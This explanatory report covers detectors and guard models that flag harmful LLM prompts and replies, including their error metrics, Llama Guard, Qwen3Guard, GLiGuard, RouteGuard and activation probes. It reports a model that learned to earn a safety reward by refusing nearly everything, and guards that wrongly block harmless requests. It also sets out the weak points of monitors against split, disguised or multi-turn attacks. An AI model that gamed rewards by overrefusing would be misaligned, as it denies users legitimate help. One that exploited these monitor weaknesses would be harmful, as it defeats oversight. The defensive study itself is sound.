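# Detecting and blocking attempts to produce harmful text with language models

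## What a detector of harmful text does and how its errors are counted

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models to the public as chatbots and coding assistants, and rent them to other firms to build products on. Most use is ordinary, but some users try to get malicious code, fraudulent messages or technical help with a weapon. Providers run detectors to catch these attempts. A detector is any system that classifies a request, a reply or a pattern of use as harmful or harmless. Many detectors are language models, and others are small statistical programs attached to a language model.

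In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat intelligence report that included several cases of researchers trying to use its models for possibly dual-use biological work, meaning work that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. David Stiefel discussed the cases in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), and was encouraged by Anthropic's statement that it had disrupted the activity every time. The statement is only partly reassuring, because a company can only report the cases it noticed. The report is good evidence that people try to misuse models, but it doesn't show how many succeed undetected.

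### How a model answers, and what refusal training adds

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input is all the text so far, including the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request (the prompt) and any earlier exchanges in the conversation. From this text it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and then a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the reply is produced one token at a time, the provider can stop it partway through. The model usually has no information about the user beyond what the text contains.

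The first stage of training, on a very large body of text, gives the model its knowledge but doesn't teach it to refuse anything. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes how developers then train the model to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model examples to imitate, including refusals to explain how to make a bomb. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare different answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In a newer variant, another AI system compares the answers using written principles.

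The result is a model that declines most plain requests for harmful help. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods change the model's surface behaviour but leave the underlying capability intact, so a jailbreak (an unusual prompt that gets past the safeguards) can still bring it out. A model that refuses a direct request may comply when the user rephrases it, breaks it into steps or sets it in a different context. Anyone able to fine-tune the model further can undo the refusals with few examples, sometimes a few dozen. Developers patch the weaknesses they learn of, but patching may make the model so cautious that it refuses ordinary medical questions.

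A separate detector is useful because wording that leads the main model to comply may not have the same effect on a second system with a different job and different training. The provider can also adjust or retrain the detector without changing the model that customers use, and can have it examine many conversations at once. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found that fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, while controls on the provider's platform can persist. These platform controls do not cover models run elsewhere. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are available to run without the developer's safeguards, decides whether to run a detector with it. Ansari also rated none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

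### Monitoring among the other safeguards

Detectors are one part of a larger set of defences. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey that Isabella Duan and colleagues published in August 2026, sorts current practice into five safeguards on three levels. At the model level, developers filter the training data and then train the model further, which includes teaching it to refuse. At the deployment level, they control access and monitor use, which includes running detectors. At the governance level, they test a model's dangerous abilities before release and use the results to decide the terms of release and which safeguards the model needs.

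Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous material, but the Frontier Model Forum gives two reasons why it falls short. Much of that material is also useful, such as data on pathogens that help a model to assist with vaccines, and a model can piece together a dangerous ability from harmless sources. A user can also put the missing knowledge into the prompt. Access control instead limits who can use which abilities, through identity checks, tiers of permission and staged releases. It can give a verified laboratory abilities that the general public does not get, but it does not by itself reveal what the laboratory's staff do with them.

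Testing a model before release determines whether it needs heavy monitoring. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains this using safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is tolerably low. If a model fails at tasks closely tied to causing severe harm, the developer can argue that it isn't capable enough to pose the risk. Once the model succeeds at those tasks, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep the risk low, and detectors become part of the evidence.

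Developers layer these defences because all current techniques have flaws, and several together can protect much better than any one (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) takes this approach, combining model alignment with blocking safeguards and monitoring. How much a second layer adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same cases. Suppose refusal training and a detector each miss one harmful request in ten. One request in a hundred gets past both if their failures are unrelated, but close to one in ten does if the same disguise works on both. Multiplying the separate failure rates may therefore give too optimistic an estimate, and testing the two safeguards together is needed to check it.

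### Where a detector can sit

A detector on the prompt acts before the model writes anything, so a correct detection prevents the harmful text from being produced. The simplest version is a second language model with a short instruction to decide whether the prompt is harmful. The Frontier Model Forum reports that this can reach high accuracy. It is prone to fail, however, when a user divides a malicious task into innocent-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts, because each prompt looks harmless on its own.

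A probe is a small classifier (a model that assigns an input to a category, here harmful or harmless) that takes the main model's internal activations as its input. The main model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe requires little extra computation and adds almost no delay. It may detect a problem even when the visible text looks benign. However, developers generally have to retrain it for every new version of the model, and it may do worse on real traffic than on the examples it learned from.

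A third place for a detector is on the reply, while the model is still writing it. Even if the user disguised the request, a useful harmful answer normally has to contain the harmful material, so a classifier that scores the text as it grows can stop the reply when that material appears. Every check adds delay, so speed matters. A classifier trained for the purpose is usually faster and uses less compute than a general language model given an instruction, though it is slower than a probe. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a number of such classifiers running in parallel, each looking for specific kinds of harm, on a service where they must handle trillions of tokens. At that scale, developers can save compute with a cascade, in which a small detector screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a larger one.

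In offline monitoring, a larger model or a human reviewer examines the whole conversation after it ends, when there is no time pressure. The conversation often makes more sense as a whole than any one message in it. Offline monitoring cannot retract a reply that the user already has, but it can find weaknesses that the faster detectors missed. Monitoring can also cover an account's whole history, where Anthropic looks for misuse that is visible only in aggregate, such as automated influence campaigns.

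The last place is outside the provider's service, in text already in circulation. A provider can watermark its output with a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but software can later find, and so trace the text back to a model. Platforms can also run their own detectors on what their users post. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists real-time labelling of synthetic content among the ways for a society to absorb harm from AI, but warns that there is little evidence so far on how well any such measure works. Unlike the other detectors, a watermark identifies machine-written text rather than harmful text, and most machine-written text is harmless.

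### What can follow a detection

A detector only produces a judgement. The provider decides what to do with it, and has a range of responses:

- It can refuse the request, with or without an explanation.
- It can send the request to a less capable model, a practice known as fallback. The user still gets an answer, though one with less dangerous ability behind it.
- It can stop a reply that the model has already begun.
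- It can let the model answer in a weakened or redirected form. When a classifier at Anthropic picks up a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt that steer the reply.
- It can pass the case to a person. At Microsoft, according to the Frontier Model Forum, authorised employees assess content when the automatic classification is not confident enough or the context is complex.
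- It can warn the user or close the account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, state that people who break or circumvent the rules may lose access. In severe cases a provider can go to the police.

These responses differ greatly in how much harm a mistake does. A wrongful refusal wastes a minute and irritates a customer, while a wrongful ban can cut a business off from a tool it depends on. Human review is slow and lets strangers read private conversations. Ansari notes that monitoring every query affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring the training of models does. A provider should therefore require much stronger evidence for a ban than for further review, even when both start from the same detector.

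### Harmful content and harmful intent

Suppose someone asks a model for a program that reports which servers on a list still run a version of some software with a known security flaw. A company's security engineer would use the program to find servers to repair, while an intruder would use it to choose targets. Their requests can be identical, and the same reply would be useful to either of them.

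The example separates two questions that a detector might answer, which are whether the text is dangerous in almost anyone's hands and whether this particular person means to do harm. The first question is enough for material such as detailed instructions for a weapon of mass destruction, which hardly any private user legitimately needs. It is not enough for most of computer security or much of biology. Anthropic's threat intelligence report, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes it, says that with biological capabilities "it is often difficult to distinguish between" beneficial and harmful purposes.

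Better classifiers cannot remove this difficulty. The engineer and the intruder send the same words, so a classifier that receives only those words must give both the same score. Unlearning, the attempt to erase selected knowledge from a model after training, does not help either. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) objects that unlearning removes knowledge regardless of context, so the engineer loses as much as the intruder.

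The provider can then set one rule for everybody and accept the consequences, which may mean deliberately blocking some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Or it can look for information outside the request, in the rest of the conversation, the account's past behaviour or a check of who the customer is. The user's own explanation is weak evidence, since an intruder can claim to be an engineer.

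The choice also affects what counts as an error. Flagging the engineer is correct if the provider's rule forbids the server-checking program to everyone, but a mistake if the rule forbids only malicious use. A published error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule the testers used to label their cases.

### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Most classifiers produce a score, for instance between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no. The provider sets a threshold, and the detector fires when the score is above it. Three measures describe how the detector performs at a given threshold.

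- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector catches.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful.

Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more harmful cases, which raises recall, and more harmless ones, which raises the false positive rate. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a conflict between recall and precision, and treats precision as a matter of avoiding false positives. That is a reasonable shorthand, but precision and the false positive rate are different quantities. When harmful cases are rare, a detector can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision, because most of the cases it flags are harmless.

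If a detector with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5% screens one million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, it catches 95 of the harmful conversations and misses 5. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or about 5,000. Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flagged conversations are harmful, so the detector's precision is a little under 2%.

The general formula, with *b* for the base rate (the share of all conversations that are harmful), is:

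precision = (recall × *b*) / (recall × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates. In the example, perfect recall would add only five correct flags and leave precision just under 2%. Reducing the false positive rate or looking at traffic in which harm is more common helps far more. The following figures all assume a recall of 95% and one million conversations.

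| Harmful conversations | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |

The base rate also explains why laboratory results can mislead. If testers try the same detector on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, it produces 950 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, a precision above 99%. Precision changes when the detector is used on a different proportion of harmful conversations, while recall and the false positive rate stay the same as long as the conversations are of the same kind.

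Whether it is acceptable for only about 2% of flagged conversations to be harmful depends on the response. That rate is quite good if the 5,095 conversations flagged out of a million only go to a second, more careful detector, but closing 5,095 accounts on that basis would be indefensible. If people reviewed every flag at five minutes each, they would need about 425 hours to find the 95 harmful conversations. Running several detectors side by side increases the number of false flags. Ten detectors with unrelated errors, each with a false positive rate of 0.5%, would together flag nearly 5% of harmless conversations.

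A provider can estimate a deployed detector's precision by having people check a sample of its flags. Recall is much harder to estimate because the provider doesn't know which harmful conversations the detector missed. Recall figures therefore usually come from test collections or from red-teaming, in which people attack a safeguard with permission to measure and improve it. These figures show how well the detector handles the attacks its testers thought of.

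The chance of at least one error grows with repeated use. The following figures assume that errors are independent from one conversation to the next. A harmless user who holds 200 conversations, at a false positive rate of 0.5%, has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful flag. An attacker who makes 20 attempts against a recall of 95% has a 64% chance that at least one gets through. But the attacker's account will have collected about 19 flags on average, compared with one for the harmless user.

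## Guard models: Llama Guard and its open successors

A guard model is a separate language model trained to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Companies and universities publish many guard models with their weights, so a firm that runs a downloaded model, or builds a product on a rented one, can add a detector without training its own. Most guard models follow a design that Meta released in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built it.

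### From language model to guard

Meta's researchers started from Llama 2, an ordinary language model with 7 billion parameters, and wrote a list of six categories of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Each category had a short description of what counts as unsafe. With this list, the people labelling the data could answer a more definite question than whether a text is harmful.

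To make training examples, the researchers took opening prompts from an Anthropic collection of conversations and replaced the original replies with new ones from an internal Llama model, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled every prompt and reply. This gave 13,997 labelled pairs, of which the researchers kept a quarter for testing. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts on criminal planning and only 89 on suicide and self-harm.

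The researchers then fine-tuned the model on prompts containing an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the list of categories, the conversation, and a description of the expected answer. The correct answer is either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. To make the model apply the list it was given instead of memorising one, the researchers removed categories at random. Sometimes they removed the violated category and changed the correct answer to "safe". A customer can therefore edit the list without retraining the guard. OpenAI's monitors that reason from a written policy take this idea much further.

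"Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the first token of the answer carries the verdict, and the guard's probability for it serves as a score:

score = P(first output token is "unsafe", given the instruction, the list and the conversation)

Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. The software inserts the question into the form and runs the guard. The word "kill" is alarming by itself, but the rest of the sentence makes its meaning clear, so a well-trained guard might give "unsafe" a probability of 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5, the question goes on to the main model. Another user asks for a message that impersonates a bank to collect customers' passwords. The request contains no violent words, but it fits the description of criminal planning and might score 0.96. The detector flags the request, and the guard then writes the category code, which the provider can log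 or use to choose a response.

The guard can run again on the main model's reply, this time with an instruction to judge the assistant. If the main model refused to write the bank message, the prompt would still be unsafe but the reply would be safe.

### The first open guards

Llama Guard was built to improve on older moderation tools such as OpenAI's 2022 classifier, a fine-tuned GPT model that returned a probability for each of a fixed set of categories, including hate, self-harm and violence. Inan and colleagues objected that such tools enforced one fixed policy, did not distinguish between judging a user's request and judging an assistant's reply, and were available only through their owners' APIs.

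Meta's researchers compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. On prompts from Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's classifier 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's classifier was slightly ahead, with 0.856 against 0.847. Adding two to four examples per category to Llama Guard's instructions raised its score there to 0.872. The large lead on Meta's data therefore reflects whose rules the labels followed as much as the quality of the classifiers.

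Two well-known successors appeared in 2024. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, aims to withstand jailbreaks and also detects whether a reply is a refusal. ShieldGemma, built on Google's Gemma models in sizes up to 27 billion parameters, answers with a single yes or no. Later comparisons mostly use F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

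Papers usually multiply this score by 100. On seven English collections of prompts, WildGuard averages 85.8 and the largest ShieldGemma, though a bigger model, averages 70.0, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

### Qwen3Guard: three grades and a verdict at every token

Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its training set has more than 1.19 million samples, many of them synthetic. The team generated pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with nearly the same wording, so that the guard would not learn to associate harmless verbs with danger. Because models trained to refuse rarely write anything unsafe, the team used models without that training to produce the unsafe replies. Other Qwen models assigned most of the labels by vote, and these votes reached an F1 above 90 on a sample that people had also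 labelled.

Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" grade between safe and unsafe, for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the provider's policy. People had labelled few such cases, so the team found them by comparing the labels of two models. It split the training data in half and trained both models on one half, adjusting the mix of safe and unsafe examples so that one model was strict and the other lenient. Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked cases as controversial where the labels differed. It then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

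The provider decides how to treat the middle grade. In strict mode it counts as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. The choice changes the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter guard a great deal:

| Collection of prompts | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |

Neither mode is better on every dataset, because the people who labelled Aegis applied a stricter standard than those who labelled OpenAI's dataset. The team's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each dataset. A provider could match that only by knowing in advance which mode suits its own traffic.

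A second version, Stream Qwen3Guard, judges a reply as the main model writes it, whereas the version described so far waits until the reply is complete. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of safety in Arabic that uses the guard, the streaming version processes all the text so far after each token and passes its internal numbers to two small classifiers, one for the grade and one for the category of harm. The Qwen team reports only a modest loss of accuracy compared with the version that waits. However, judging at every token creates many more chances for a false alarm, and if the provider stops the reply at the first harmful verdict, one mistake is enough to cut off a long, harmless reply.

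A guard can also help train the model it protects. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning on a small model, Qwen3-4B. When safety was the only goal, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, as judged by a different Qwen model, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% because the model learned to earn the reward by refusing. Training with a second reward, which also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, gave 86.5% safe replies and a refusal rate of 5.3%.

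### GLiGuard: a classifier that writes nothing

A guard that writes its verdict as text runs once for every token it produces. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLiGuard* that this is wasteful because the task is classification. Their guard, from the company Fastino Labs, has 0.3 billion parameters and generates no text.

GLiGuard's input begins with a schema, which lists questions and their possible answers in plain words, such as "prompt safety" with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". A marker precedes each label, and the text to be judged follows the schema. The network is an encoder, so each position can draw on both earlier and later positions. After one pass, the numbers at each marker represent that label in the context of the whole text, and a small shared network turns them into a score. GLiGuard can therefore make several classifications at once: whether the prompt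 and the reply are each safe, whether the reply is a refusal, which of 14 categories of harm apply, and which of 11 kinds of jailbreak the prompt resembles.

Fixed rules combine the answers. By default, a prompt counts as unsafe if the answer to the safety question is "unsafe" or if any category of harm applies. Adding the second condition raised F1 from 95.8 to 99.0 on HarmBench, a collection of attacks, but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's set, which has more borderline prompts. Also flagging prompts based on the jailbreak answer lowered F1 on OpenAI's set to 66.9, so the developers left that rule out of the default.

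GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds on a short text, compared with 426 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Size explains only part of the difference, since ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, took 85 milliseconds because it writes only one word. GLiGuard's average F1 was 87.7 on prompts and 82.7 on replies, while the best larger guards reached 89.4 and 84.1. It would fit well as the fast first stage of a cascade, but it scored only 74.3 on XSTest, a collection built around harmless requests that sound dangerous, while WildGuard scored 94.7.

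### Reasoning in latent slots

Some guards write out their reasoning before they decide, which can help with ambiguous requests. ARBITER, the guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), makes the best case that a prompt is harmless, then the best case that it is harmful, and compares the two. This took almost ten seconds per prompt on a fast graphics processor, which is far too long for checking prompts before a chatbot answers.

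The same researchers then looked for a way to keep this structure without having the guard write out its reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, which appends 32 artificial tokens that correspond to no words to the prompt: eight for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful reading and sixteen for the comparison. The guard processes the prompt and these tokens in a single pass. Each position can draw on those before it, so the comparison tokens have access to both readings. The guard then writes its verdict and the phrases that make the prompt unsafe.

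Training gives the slots their content. ARBITER writes its three passages for each training prompt, and the researchers summarise its activations for each passage as a vector *h*. They summarise the matching slots in LR-Guard as a vector *z* and adjust LR-Guard to reduce the sum, over the three passages, of

1 − cos(*h*, *z*)

Each term is zero when the two vectors point the same way. Training also rewards predicting the correct label and matching ARBITER's label probabilities, and the researchers reduce ARBITER's influence on prompts it got wrong.

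LR-Guard took about half a second per prompt, 19.4 times faster than ARBITER, and was 10.9 times faster when handling 50 prompts together. Its F1 was higher than ARBITER's in six of nine combinations of training and test data, and the two never differed by more than 1.5 points. To test whether the slots influence the verdict, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another prompt. Activations from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered the guard's confidence in the right answer, while activations from a prompt with the same label raised it on average. This is decent evidence that the slots contribute to the verdict.

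A separate component can turn the slots back into readable reasoning when an auditor asks for it. One annotator checked 100 examples and found that all three passages kept ARBITER's meaning in 72 of them. In 15, the reconstructed comparison did not match the guard's own verdict. An auditor shouldn't treat the reconstructed text as a record of why the guard reached its verdict.

### GuardZoo and RouteGuard

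All these guards use one model for every kind of harm. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (May 2026), Mo, Wen and colleagues tested whether that is a good idea. They built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples from nine existing collections, relabelled under a common list of 15 unsafe categories. The list ranges from hate speech and self-harm to cyberattacks and AI agents that act without permission. About half the samples are unsafe, and 35% of those fall into more than one category.

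The researchers call GuardZoo human-annotated, but trained annotators decided the labels for only the harder samples, 12,327 of 32,460. Three commercial language models first labelled every sample, and the researchers kept the models' label for the 20,133 samples where all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories. Any mistake that the three models share would therefore remain in the benchmark.

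Without further training, the best guard correctly classified 77% of cases as safe or unsafe. The guards were much worse at naming the right categories, with a best F1 of 40.8 averaged over the 15 categories. Much of that failure occurred because the guards had learned different lists of categories. After fine-tuning on GuardZoo's own categories, the best single guard reached an F1 of 70.5.

Mo and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to interference between threats, which need different decision boundaries but share one set of parameters. For example, an agent that deletes emails without permission breaks a rule about agents, but nothing in the text would look harmful to a content filter. Their alternative, RouteGuard, has a router and five specialists, each a Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters. The router identifies which kinds of threat may be present, if any, and only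 the matching specialists run. The system reports every violation they find.

The best evidence for interference is a comparison of the specialists with single guards, each scored by F1 on the categories within one field:

| Field | Specialist, 0.6 billion | Single guard, 0.6 billion | Single guard, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
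| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |

The advantage is large for agent safety, where the small specialist outperforms a single guard more than ten times its size. There is no advantage for non-violent misconduct, and the large single guard performs better on social risks, which include hate speech and misinformation. Interference seems to be a real problem for threats that differ sharply from ordinary harmful content and a minor one elsewhere.

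The complete system's results were also mixed. On data from the sources it trained on, RouteGuard's largest version scored 71.0 across the 15 categories, barely above the best single guard's 70.5, and it matched single guards at telling safe from unsafe content. On two collections held out of training, its F1 pooled over all category labels was 53, against 46 for the best single guard. The largest version also has more total parameters than the guards it beat, with an 8-billion-parameter router in front of the specialists.

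RouteGuard's practical advantage may be easier maintenance. When a new threat appears, a developer can train one small specialist and update the router with a fifth of the data, without retraining the other specialists. When the researchers trained single guards on one field after another, the guards became worse at naming categories. But RouteGuard depends heavily on its router, because no specialist runs if the router wrongly reports no threat.

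### Why scores from different benchmarks don't compare

A guard's score on one benchmark is a surprisingly poor predictor of its score on another. LR-Guard, trained on WildGuard's data, wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless prompts in WildGuard's test set but 40% of those in Aegis 2.0. ShieldGemma looks overcautious in *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards, because the share of safe cases it wrongly flagged was much larger than the share of unsafe cases it missed. Yet its larger versions have an F1 of only about 60 on HarmBench, where most prompts are harmful and a low score mainly reflects missed attacks.

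Differences between the guards' lists of categories cause part of this. The Qwen team tested guards on its own Chinese collection about politically sensitive topics, which the Qwen policy includes as a category of harm. Its 8-billion-parameter guard scored 88.6 on the prompts, and the best competitor scored 48.3. The other guards were trained on different rules, so the gap doesn't show that they would be worse at detecting other harms, such as fraud.

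Benchmarks also use different standards for labelling prompts. The Qwen team suggests that some labellers let a borderline prompt through and rely on the model to answer it safely, while others want the prompt blocked. This would explain why benchmarks differ more in their labels for prompts than in their labels for replies.

Individual labels can be wrong or impossible to judge. When Zaratiana and colleagues examined GLiGuard's errors, they found a request for a hit man labelled safe and a question about how to "wipe out the competition" labelled unsafe. Some samples are fragments of longer conversations, such as "Yes, that is the one", which nobody could classify without the rest. The researchers conclude that problems with the labels account for a substantial share of the apparent errors. But they give no count, and they were judging their own product's mistakes, so their finding is a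 reason to distrust small differences in scores but can't be used to correct them.

The threshold also matters, and researchers can set it differently for different guards. Zaratiana and colleagues compared GLiGuard with Qwen3Guard in strict mode only. Qwen3Guard averages 88.7 in that mode on their five collections of prompts, 1.0 points ahead of GLiGuard. With the better mode for each collection, as in Qwen's own report, it would average 91.2 and lead by 3.5 points.

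Some guards also have an advantage because their training and test data come from the same source. GLiGuard was trained on WildGuard's training set, and WildGuard's test set is one of its nine benchmarks. The test prompts are new to GLiGuard, but the same project collected and labelled them, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar traffic.

Like precision, F1 drops when harmful cases are rare. With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, F1 falls from 97 when half the cases are harmful to below 4 when one in 10,000 is. A provider choosing a guard should ask for recall and the false positive rate separately, and preferably measure both on its own traffic, labelled by its own rules.

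### Harmless requests that guards flag

GLiGuard's developers found that it tends to wrongly flag words with harmful associations and short texts with too little context. For example, it flagged a question about family gatherings as hate and the fragment "Her email inbox" as a violation of privacy. It also often missed harmful requests inside elaborate fiction.

On XSTest, which directly measures sensitivity to alarming words, LR-Guard wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless prompts and ARBITER 4.8%, so weighing a harmless reading against a harmful one seems to help. *PGuard* (2026) presents a newer guard that checks text as the model writes it, and reports results on real harmless traffic. Its versions blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of text queries on average, fewer than either version of Qwen3Guard in the comparison. These rates are still high for a detector that blocks requests by itself, since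 even the lowest would produce about 37,000 wrongful refusals per million harmless queries.

The same versions of PGuard blocked only 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless replies. A reply gives the guard more information because it shows how the main model understood the request. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) take this reasoning further for models that accept images as well as text. They argue that guards block too much because they ignore how the main model would have replied. If the main model would have refused a harmful request or answered with a warning, blocking the request prevents no harmful text.

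Li and Zhan's system, OutGuard, predicts from the main model's activations whether the reply will be harmful, before the reply is complete. In training, they counted a case as harmful only when the main model had produced harmful content, so harmful requests that ended in a refusal or a warning counted as safe. On its own test set, OutGuard wrongly blocked 6% to 7% of safe cases, depending on the main model, and missed 1% to 6% of harmful ones. Most rival guards, in their published form, wrongly blocked more than 60% of safe cases.

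That comparison favors OutGuard, because the rivals had been trained to judge requests, while the test was based on replies. When Li and Zhan retrained one rival on their own labels, its rate of wrongful blocks fell from above 60% to between 11% and 13%. So most of the improvement came from changing what counts as an error, and a smaller part came from OutGuard's design. OutGuard's rate of wrongful blocks rose to between 21% and 26% on unfamiliar data. On harmless XSTest prompts, which the researchers had paired with matching images, it was 58% for one main model and 63% for the other.

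Judging the likely reply also relies on the main model's refusals, which a jailbreak may remove on the next attempt. A provider that ignores harmful requests that the model refuses would lose its record of who keeps trying. It can keep that record by running both checks, using the reply check to decide what to block and only logging the results of the prompt check.

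## Detectors that read a model's internal activations

OutGuard predicts harm from the main model's activations, while the other guards process text. A probe is the simplest detector that uses activations, and may have only one weight per activation. Google runs probes in Gemini, and Anthropic's deployed cascade contains one.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers in order. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in most of the studies below, has 32 layers, and each produces a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe reuses these activations, whereas asking the model to assess its own conversation would require generating more text.

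### How a probe computes and learns its score

Call the activations at one token in one layer *h*. A linear probe has a list of weights *w*, one for each activation, and a constant *b*. It computes

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The product *w* · *h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ converts this sum to a score between 0 and 1, and the detector fires if the score is above the threshold.

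Developers learn *w* and *b* from prompts that people have labelled harmful (*y* = 1) or harmless (*y* = 0). They run each prompt through the language model, store the activations and adjust the probe to reduce the sum, over all prompts, of

loss = −*y* log(score) − (1 − *y*) log(1 − score)

The loss is small when harmful prompts score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. In each round of training, every prompt adds (*y* − score) × *h* to *w* and (*y* − score) to *b*, both multiplied by a step size. This training does not change the language model.

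Suppose a model had only two activations. A request for a password-stealing program gives *h* = (2, 0.5), and a question about resetting one's own password gives *h* = (0.5, 1.5). Training starts with *w* and *b* at zero, so both prompts score 0.5. With a step size of 1, the harmful prompt adds (1, 0.25) to *w* and the harmless one adds (−0.25, −0.75), which makes *w* = (0.75, −0.5). Their changes to *b* cancel out, so it stays at zero. The harmful prompt now has a total of 0.75 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 and a score of 0.78. The harmless one has a total of −0.375 and a score of 0.41. A threshold of 0.5 now separates them, and more rounds of training would widen the gap.

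This probe divides a plane with a straight line, and a real one does the same in thousands of dimensions. Training does not guarantee that the dividing line depends on whether the text is harmful. If all the harmful examples were short commands and all the harmless ones were long questions, a probe that measured length would reduce the loss just as well as one that detected harm.

A probe can compute a total *z* = *w* · *h* + *b* for every token, but the provider needs one verdict on the whole text. For example, a text of 1,000 tokens might contain ten consecutive tokens that belong to a harmful request and have *z* = 5, while the other 990 have *z* = −2.

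- The mean is −1.93, so the probe lets the text through. The more harmless text surrounds the request, the less the request affects the mean.
- The maximum is 5, so the probe flags the text. It would also flag a harmless text with a single stray token at 5.
- A moving average *m* starts at zero and changes with each token to α*z* + (1 − α)*m*. The text's score is the highest value that *m* reaches. With α = 0.5, one stray token at 5 lifts *m* from −2 to 1.5, while ten in a row lift it almost to 5. A threshold of 3 would catch the request and ignore the stray token.

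### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these methods on requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to detect because they resemble the everyday work of programmers and security staff. The researchers used activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 3,200 training examples, none of them long. Their results informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

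The researchers tested the probes on different kinds of input. Some test prompts contained whole codebases and were close to a million tokens long. Others were conversations that became harmful over several turns, or attacks that a language model had rewritten to disguise them. The researchers used separate data to set each probe's threshold, minimising a weighted average of the error rates in which wrongly flagging ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as missing an attack. The table shows some of the results, and its last row is for a language model instructed to classify prompts.

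| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, sliding window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
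| Gemini 2.5 Flash with an instruction | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

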